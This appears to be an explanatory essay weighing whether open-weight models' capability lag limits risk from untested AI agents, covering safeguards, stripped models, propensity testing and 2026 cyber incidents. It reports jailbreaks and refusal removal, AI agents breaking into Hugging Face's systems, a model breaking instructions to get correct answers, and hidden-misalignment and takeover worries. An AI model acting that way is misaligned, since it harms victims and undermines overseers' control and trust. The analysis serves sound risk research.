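# Does the Capability Lag of Open-Weight Models Limit the Risk from AI Agents That Nobody Has Safety-Tested?

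## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to it. Developers and government institutes test some agents for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and publish some of their findings. Many other agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and nobody has published a safety test for most of these agents. A common view is that the untested agents add little risk because their models are months behind the best ones, which evaluators have already examined.

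### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, only through its developer's interface. "Open source" is a stricter term. Most developers who publish weights don't publish their training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

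The difference matters for safety because most safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, depend on control over access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the loss of that control as permanent. The table lists what is lost.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
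|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can see how people use the model | Private copies run out of the developer's sight |
| Classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests and answers) | They run on the developer's servers | Users can switch off any filter that ships with the weights |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out people who misuse the model | Users need no account |
| Fixes | One update reaches every user | Old copies keep their flaws unless their owners choose to update |
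| Withdrawal | The developer can take the model offline | Hosting sites can delete the file, but downloaded copies remain |
| Trained refusals | Users can try to talk their way round them | They come with the download, and users can remove them |

A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor and filter its own service, but those customers can leave and run the same model elsewhere. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a closed model whose developer can cut off access if a government judges it a security concern. Developers cannot cut off access to published weights, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had already concluded in *Public Safety* that reversing a release is not feasible.

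The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

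Trained refusals are the one common safeguard that stays with the weights when they are copied, since training writes them into the model itself. Removing them costs far less than training a new model. An open-weight model without them is a stripped model. The Combating Terrorism Center's article presents a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that included two stripped models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier defence, because the model then learns less harmful knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that, in joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this filtering was over ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added later. Filtering well at the scale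 of the web remains an open problem.

### Which agents safety evaluations cover

Evaluators concentrate on the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, and adds open models "where relevant". Some exercises are broader, such as Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. But the pilot asked the models single text questions and did not test what they would do as agents.

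Even well-known agents often lack published safety tests of their own. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a reader could at least look up tests of the underlying model. The index covered only publicly available products with a large following or a sizeable developer, so it would have excluded a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private server.

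"Unevaluated agents" here means agents that the published evaluations do not represent. There are three kinds:

- Stripped open models. Somebody downloads a chat model without its refusals and connects it to a command line at home.
- Criminal tools. A seller on a crime forum rents out a service that writes phishing emails and sends them.
- Agents trained for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute found that small open models, after extra training in persuasion, could rival larger and more expensive ones at changing people's minds.

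The kinds overlap, since a criminal tool may well contain a stripped model. Developers also retrain open models for legitimate purposes, such as drafting legal documents or writing up medical notes, but the published test of the original no longer applies to the retrained model.

Two papers have counted stripped models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), on the use of such models in cybercrime, found 11,598 among more than 700,000 hosted models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories (project pages holding files) linked to the removal of safeguards. Of those, 3,471 held original stripped models and 8,164 held compressed copies, so the number of distinct models is well below 12,360. The paper also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to a stripped model.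 These counts don't measure how much people use the models, or for what. They also leave out modified copies that were never uploaded, which NTIA warned are hard to monitor.

### Capability and propensity

Safety tests measure both capability, which is what an agent is able to do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. As an example of capability without propensity, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

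To measure capability, an evaluator sets a task and tries to get the best performance out of the model. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts and tools, more computing time and extra training, and it can change the result considerably. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, success on a set of its cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a maximum, and people outside the laboratory may put more effort into elicitation than the evaluator did.

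Measuring propensity requires a different design. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a job it can finish with either a safe tool or a harmful one, puts the agent under pressure, and records which tool it picks. Because either tool would do the job, the choice reflects a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Tendencies can also change with the instructions a model receives. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses different instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and scores its answers at each point.

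Results of this sort carry over poorly from one agent to another. Much of the existing testing consists of asking a bare model what it would do in a described situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that an agent built on the same model instead receives a stream of emails, files and chat messages in which nobody spells out the dilemma, and has tools that let it act. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that evaluation has leaned heavily towards capability. Saying that one model is six months behind another also describes only capability.

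### A lag in months and a gap in score

People describe the distance between open and closed models in two ways. The capability lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open model on a given date. The two measures can change quite differently over time.

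On a hypothetical test, the best closed model scores 100 at month 0. The best closed score rises by 2 points a month for the first year and by 5 points a month after that. Open models follow the same path six months later.

| Month | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 12 | 6 months |
| 18 | 154 | 124 | 30 | 6 months |
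| 24 | 184 | 154 | 30 | 6 months |

Open models reached every level six months after closed models throughout, but the score gap between them grew much wider in the second year. While progress is steady, the score gap is the monthly gain multiplied by the lag, which is 2 × 6 = 12 in the first year and 5 × 6 = 30 by month 18. The score gap can also disappear without open developers speeding up. If closed models stopped improving at month 24, open models would match them at month 30.

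Which measure to use depends on the question. The lag in months shows how soon a dangerous ability will reach people whom no developer can cut off. The score gap shows how far apart the models are at a given time, which matters, for instance, when a defender with the best closed model faces an attacker with the best open one.

*Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. On such a scale, a given difference in score corresponds to the same ratio of odds of success at every level.

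The lag also depends on which closed models count as the frontier. Suppose the closed developer in the example had finished its month-12 model in month 9 and shared it with a few chosen customers until the public launch. If an open model matches it in month 18, the lag is six months from the launch but nine months from when the first customers got access. For anyone with early access, the extra three months are part of the preparation window, the time defenders have to act before a closed capability appears in an open-weight model.

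### The argument and what it turns on

The argument is that unevaluated agents lag behind the frontier, which evaluators have already tested, so the risk from these agents is no greater than what those tests have shown.

A "bounded" risk can still be large. If tests show that frontier models can do serious damage, the bound is high, and the lag only delays the danger. The argument also depends on weights becoming public only when a developer decides to publish them. A thief who copied the weights of a leading closed model would have a frontier model with no lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though it judged that current security might not hold against the most capable attackers.

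Defenders of the argument think the lag keeps unevaluated agents a minor risk. Critics reply that the lag only delays the risk, and that the argument ignores models' propensity to cause harm. Much of the dispute is about measurement, including the size of the lag. Estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. Some tests set short exercises, while others use a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out an attack of many steps. Another question is whether the lag has narrowed since 2024, because a shrinking lag would give less protection each year.

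Testing frontier models bounds the risk from open models only if no open model can do more than the tested ones, even after someone has retrained it or stripped it of its safeguards. That needs separate evidence, because the persuasion result above suggests that narrow training can make a small model much more capable. A lag of several months also protects people only if defenders get access to the better models and repair their systems in time.

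We can check both sides' claims against records of real incidents, which show whether the agents that caused harm were unevaluated or were tested products of large developers. The remaining questions are how capable unevaluated agents would have to be to become the main source of risk, and how far below the frontier that level of capability is.

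## The case that the lag keeps unevaluated agents a minor risk

In its strongest form the case has four premises:

1. Capability is roughly ordered. Whatever an open-weight model can do, some closed model could do months earlier.
2. Evaluators test the leading closed models, so they find dangerous abilities before those abilities appear in models that anyone can download.
3. Defenders have stronger models than attackers who rely on open weights, and they have months in which to prepare.
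4. Serious harm takes capability. An agent that tends to misbehave but can do little will do little damage.

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks in January, and an open-weight model gains the same ability in July. Evaluators discover the closed model's ability in January and warn the hospitals, which spend the next six months fixing their systems using better models than the attackers will have. By the time someone removes the open model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital has fixed the weaknesses it could have exploited.

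The argument depends most on the premise about defenders, because the earlier arrival of closed models reduces the risk only if people use the advance notice it gives them. If the hospitals had done nothing, the attack would still succeed in July despite the evaluators' warning.

Open-weight models don't trail closed ones on every task. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw in web applications, where the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they requested. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 39 percent, and the best Claude model scored 37. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media (*More Mythos-like models are coming*) that turning a suspected flaw into a working attack was harder than finding one, and that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos Preview at doing so.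 Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners in April 2026.

By October the ranking of the top models was less clear. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to publish the weights by 4 November, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of several benchmarks. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) that it was about 20 points behind Astra on a test of scientific work. Three other models also scored higher than Kimi on the index, so by that measure it was still behind the best closed model, though not behind every leading developer.

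The history of bioterrorism supports the fourth premise. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median number of deaths is zero among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list. The attackers wanted to kill people but mostly didn't know how. This is reassuring only while the models available to such people can't supply the missing skill.

### Where the argument comes from

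The argument grew out of a debate about whether developers should publish weights at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method. A fraudster who writes phishing emails serves here as an illustration:

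1. Specify the threat. The fraudster wants a company's staff to give away their passwords.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with closed models.
3. Assess the existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, for example by making more of the emails succeed.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. A filter that blocks suspicious links works whoever wrote the email.
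6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in some cases. For threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to tell whether it was low.

The US government took up the question at about the same time. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, an executive order of October 2023 had asked for input on the risks of open models. The NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor open models.

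If an open model's marginal risk is measured against the closed frontier, a model that lags behind that frontier seems to add little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses this comparison when it reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. But it calls the added risk minimal only where an open model repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Criminals had no access to Mythos Preview, so an open model with the same abilities would add a great deal to what they could do, even if it arrived a year later.

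Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use compute efficiency to explain why the best-funded developers reach each ability first. Compute efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. When it rises, an access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect gives every developer, including the largest, more performance for the same money.

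Some made-up numbers show how the two effects produce a lag. Efficiency doubles every year, and an ability takes 100 units of computing power to train in year 0. A developer with 100 units gets it at once. A developer with 25 units must wait for efficiency to double twice, so it gets the ability in year 2. By then the larger developer's 100 units do the work of 400. With budgets fixed, the lag is

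lag = doubling time × log₂(larger budget ÷ smaller budget),

which here is 1 year × log₂(4) = 2 years. If efficiency doubled every six months instead, the lag would shrink to one year, while the larger developer would still have four times the computing power. Faster progress would therefore leave defenders less time without removing their advantage in strength.

The calculation assumes that each developer builds every ability on its own. But a smaller developer can gain some abilities more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. And a user of open weights doesn't train a model from scratch, so the relevant budget is that of the developer that publishes the model.

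The next idea was that society should use the interval to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments and companies to adapt to dangerous abilities as well as limiting them. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner named the interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner distinguishes between two policy aims: tracking the most advanced systems, which remain expensive and few, and keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals. She thinks the second aim fails in the long run because the cost of any fixed ability keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip just a couple of years later. Restrictions would have to become ever more invasive to keep up, so she would rather use the time before the ability spreads to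 make society harder to hurt.

In her account, the buffer differs from the capability lag because it begins when experts can clearly forecast that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. In the hospital example, the buffer would be eight months if experts had clearly forecast the ability the previous November, but three if nobody noticed it until April. Governments can lengthen the buffer by improving forecasts or by delaying the spread of the ability, and Toner favours both. She suggests using it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, and much of this work doesn't involve AI. She adds that she isn't an expert in either field.

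Toner's essay discusses a stronger version of the premise about defenders in a footnote. Some people argue that whoever has the best model can always defend against weaker ones, for example by using GPT-6 against attacks planned with GPT-5. This argument depends on the score gap and requires no waiting period. Toner thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparing.

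She doesn't conclude that the risk is minor. The buffer might be too short, the repairs too hard, or a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Her argument also doesn't cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control. She writes that she has explained herself badly if readers come away thinking they can relax.

### Who makes the argument in 2026

Alexander comes closest to stating this case in full. In August 2026 he estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open model, and he expected the lead to last. He reasoned that if the closed models are safe and the open ones are not, the closed models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare. But he also says that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so it is far from certain that the closed models will be.

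He applies this reasoning only to an AI takeover. Misuse by criminals worries him more. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small disaster to come first and relies on governments to react to it. He accepts that this might mean billions of dollars in damage from hacking. He also gives the best counterargument, that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when it would still be small.

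Lambert made a narrower case in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2026. He called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a closed ability "a total blessing". He also argued that few people could run an open copy of Mythos, which he roughly estimated would take around 100 high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day. It would therefore give the best attackers a better tool, but not the average teenager. The cost is less of a barrier than it sounds, because some companies now sell online access to stripped models, so customers don't need their own chips. Lambert was also unsure how much defenders could repair in a few months of private access to Mythos, and what they would never fix.

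The same premise can be a reason for alarm. After a wave of software vulnerabilities in October 2026, a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University wrote in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* that the lead of America's frontier laboratories was "the most valuable defensive asset we have", but he thought that lead was shrinking.

Most prominent supporters of open models base their case on something other than the capability lag. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, it had 235 by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic didn't sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reads the letter as a response to a possible White House ban on Chinese open models.

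The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They answer that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of the attackers, and that many teams can find and fix flaws in open models. They don't mention the lag. A shrinking lag would help their case, because defenders could download better models, but it would weaken the argument from the lag, which depends on open models staying behind. Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch in July that open models had almost caught up and that they made cyber defence easier.

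Nvidia's own statement is closer to an argument about marginal risk. The company told Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but it doesn't address how much larger the risks become when the developer can't cut off any user's access.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also points to defence. He thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Philip Rathle, technology chief of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews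 in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to a capable enough closed one. If Rathle is right, Hugging Face lacked the stronger model that the argument from the lag assumes defenders have.

US officials have mostly discussed open models as a competition with China. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, made that competition more urgent in July. Axios reported that the White House AI adviser David Sacks had championed open-weight AI, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Zvi relays a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had met with several laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up. None of these positions depends on the lag making open models safe, and an American open model that caught up would shorten the lag.

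Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models, thinks defenders have the advantage for other reasons. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he notes that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack. He thinks AI helps skilled attackers less than it helps defenders, because skilled teams could already break into any organisation they chose. He wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring. But he also says that open models are only a few months behind, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed ones by removing their safeguards and training them further.

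### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before the October vulnerabilities became public, Lambert went further than the argument from the lag, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more cyberattacks, with existing problems worsening faster but no sudden jump. As evidence, he cited GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he judged to have reached Mythos's level. He saw little public sign of change more than a month after its release.

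That evidence doesn't test his claim very well. GLM-5.3 came out months after Anthropic had given Mythos to selected defenders, whereas a leak in April would have given them no head start. A month is also a short time to look for harm, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims need time to notice an attack.

On 30 October he returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stands by it, though he says he is nervous and not a cyber expert. He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, citing the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". He also still thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. His example is an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any visitor using Firefox. A criminal would still have had to get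 people to visit the site.

He mostly regrets the word "fine". He says he should have defined it and given more credit to people in AI safety who soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Readers who already expected hard times might call that fine, he writes, but for anyone else the word understates what is coming.

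In April he called the delay a blessing, but by early autumn he thought the world could have managed without it. His October essay makes the remaining disagreement partly about how much damage counts as minor, and more measurements of the lag won't settle that.

### The strongest systems as the larger danger

Some people also give weaker models a low priority because they expect the worst outcomes to come from the most capable systems, including unreleased ones. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urge policymakers to consider that Mythos might escape human control, since most of the discussion had been about misuse. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, which is also a concern about the most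 capable systems.

Alexander argues that criminals with open models will cause visible damage and governments will respond, whereas a superintelligent system planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready. Waiting for a warning would therefore be a mistake, so he would focus limited political influence on frontier systems. His argument holds only if possible harm rises so steeply with capability that a few very strong systems matter more than a great many weaker ones, but it does not depend on how defenders use the lag.

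The Hugging Face break-in is the usual evidence for this view. Saxe told ChinaTalk, in *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, that the models responsible were still in training at OpenAI, and that several other organisations had had similar incidents within about a year. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* attributes such cases more to poor security at the companies than to a failure to give AI systems the right goals. It also directs its remedies at the developers, arguing that they should be liable for what their agents do.

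But the break-in counts against the premise that evaluators see dangerous abilities first, because a model that nobody outside the company could use did real damage before any published test could have described it. Concern about the strongest actors can also be a reason to worry about open weights. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is easy to worry too much about terrorists and that a more central danger is a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. States can afford to retrain a free model, and Saxe expects them to turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons.

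## The case that the lag only delays the risk and says nothing about propensity

Critics make two independent objections to the argument that the capability lag limits the risk. The first is that the lag delays the danger without reducing it, because the harm an agent can do depends on its own capabilities, even if better agents exist. The second is that testing a well-behaved assistant doesn't show how often a different agent will try to cause harm.

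### How much a delay is worth

In the hospital example, the open-weight model is still six months behind the frontier in July, but it can break into any hospital that has not improved its defenses since January. If the lag is L months, its only effect is that open models reach a dangerous level of capability L months after closed ones.

Some invented figures show how little a delay achieves by itself. Suppose criminals with this ability would cost hospitals $1 million a month, and count the damage over the five years from January. With no lag the total is $60 million. With a lag of six months it is

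$1 million × (60 − 6) = $54 million,

or 10 percent less. If the hospitals also spend those six months fixing half of their weaknesses, and the damage halves as a result, the total falls to $27 million. Of the $33 million saved, the delay alone accounts for $6 million and the repairs for the rest.

Release also can't be undone. The UK AI Security Institute writes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An engineer writing on jyn.dev in September 2026 argued that if the US and Europe banned websites from hosting a dangerous open model, the model would reappear on file-sharing sites.

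Each new frontier ability then reaches open-weight models after a delay. The same engineer estimates that Z.ai's GLM models are three to six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and expects a GLM model to match GPT-6 Astra within a year.

Events in 2026 moved faster than at least one insider expected. In June, Converge Digest (2026) reported that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, had warned that advanced cyber capabilities could reach open-weight models in 7 to 10 months. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the call to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users.

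Clinton's shortest estimate pointed to January 2027, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Claude Mythos Preview "have now arrived" among potential attackers. Their post describes a model that can build a complete working attack on a piece of software without human help.

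*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 56 of 410. It also describes a test in which a researcher gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws. The researcher spent 20 minutes on the task, and the model worked for eight hours, at a cost of $20.40, and combined the flaws into a working attack.

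GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed model when it did this. ExploitBench also has a score that gives partial credit for unfinished attacks, on which jyn.dev lists GLM-5.3 at 54.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 100 percent. That gap doesn't protect people whose browsers GLM-5.3 can already break into.

### What SaferAI and Anthropic propose

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model some months behind can be more dangerous than a frontier model if nothing stops people from misusing it. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", a rule based on what a model can do, regardless of how far it trails the frontier. By contrast, the White House's voluntary review of cyber risk reportedly covers certain closed frontier models but no open ones.

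In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denies ever seeking a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor their use and can't withdraw them. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If nobody can recall a model once it is released, only a test before release could prevent the harm.

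He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and open weights are his second concern. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to an army. Such a model could have no published safety tests even though it was not open-weight, and we could not infer anything about it from the lag of open models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and free models compete with them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. In October, Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, said that open models carry "more risk by definition". *Ředitel Anthropic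 varuje před open source AI modely*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, pointed out that his company was competing with open developers and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei replies that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would protect firms like his but do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

This interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims against what others say, and some of the claims are better supported than others. Companies with the opposite interest accept that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Z.ai acknowledged before publishing GLM-5.3's weights that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Centrum.cz reports that OpenAI gives a similar warning in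 the documentation of its open-weight models.

Like Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI published its own assessment twelve days before Anthropic's account.

The comparison of safeguards is weaker evidence. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and report that the same techniques failed against Claude. But Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the failure of a few simple techniques doesn't show that Claude is secure. The delay objection still holds if Claude isn't secure, because it depends only on GLM-5.3 being dangerous and on nobody being able to take it back.

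### Why propensity findings don't carry over

If evaluators try hard to get the best closed model to take over a power station's control system and it fails, a weaker model will probably fail too, although special training can make a weaker model better at one task. Testing one model therefore gives some evidence about many others.

The capability lag does not limit an agent's propensity to cause harm. An assistant refuses to write ransomware because its developer trained it to refuse, and somebody else can train a less capable model to comply. A debt-collection company might train another model to recover as much money as possible, and that model might learn to threaten people, which the assistant would have refused to do. Either agent could cause harm more often than the assistant without being more capable.

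The number of harmful acts an agent commits is the product of three quantities:

harmful acts = opportunities × share of opportunities in which it tries × share of attempts that succeed.

A capability test puts a limit on only the last quantity. The table uses invented figures for four agents, each with 1,000 opportunities to do harm. The strong agents succeed in 80 percent of their attempts and the weak ones in 20 percent.

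| | Tries in 1 of 1,000 cases | Tries in 500 of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 0.8 harmful acts | 400 harmful acts |
| Weak agent | 0.2 harmful acts | 100 harmful acts |

Evaluators who test the strong agent, which rarely tries, expect 0.8 harmful acts. They can correctly infer that a weaker agent succeeds in at most 80 percent of its attempts, but not that it commits at most 0.8 harmful acts. The weak agent that tries half the time is expected to commit 125 times that many. From the limit on ability, they can conclude only that a weaker agent would commit at most 800 harmful acts if it tried at every opportunity. That ceiling rises with the number of opportunities, and nobody controls how many copies of a downloaded model people run.

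The weak agent is a quarter as likely to succeed as the strong one, so it completes more harmful acts if it tries more than four times as often. Here it tries 500 times as often. The table counts acts, not damage, so it doesn't show that the weak agent is more dangerous overall. One success by a strong agent might do more damage than a hundred by a weak one.

Anthropic's safety argument for its own models shows how little such findings carry over to other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is very unlikely in the models it covers. The argument relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and direct assessments of them. Somebody who retrains GLM-5.3 in private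 can't rely on any of this evidence, except perhaps the experiments. The report also lists as a limitation that propensities might change suddenly as models grow, so Anthropic doesn't treat even its own earlier findings as a guarantee.

Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), reports that Amodei worries less about distillation's commercial effects than about a copy that inherits a model's dangerous abilities without the mechanisms meant to prevent their misuse. Removing the safeguards from a published model is even quicker. Kumari reports that several developers had released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Kumari also reports that Anthropic's own modified copy refused only 2 to 3 percent of requests on two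 sets of harmful tasks, down from over 90 percent, while keeping broadly similar scientific ability.

Some tendencies seem to appear in closed models first. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios and, in a separate evaluation, broke explicit instructions to get correct answers. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, this followed a progression already seen in closed models. If developers train their models in similar ways, bad behaviour found in a frontier model may be a useful warning about an open model that arrives later. But good behaviour in a closed model is no reason to expect the same from an agent that someone has deliberately retrained.

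### The replies

Defenders of the argument can answer that weak agents fail even when they try to cause harm. This answers the propensity objection, because if no attempts succeed, the number of harmful acts is zero however often the agent tries. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 matched closed models on short technical tasks but solved none of the long attack scenarios, because it couldn't keep a chain of dependent steps going. But the reply holds only until a more capable open model comes out, so it doesn't answer the delay objection. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released about two months after GLM-5.2, completed 3 of 13 scenarios.

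A better answer is to assume that every agent is willing to do harm and ask how much damage its abilities would allow. Frontier capability tests can then set an upper limit on the damage from each attack, whatever the agent's propensity. But the tests haven't found frontier models incapable of serious harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do with it, so a limit based on Mythos is too high to support the claim that less capable agents are a minor risk.

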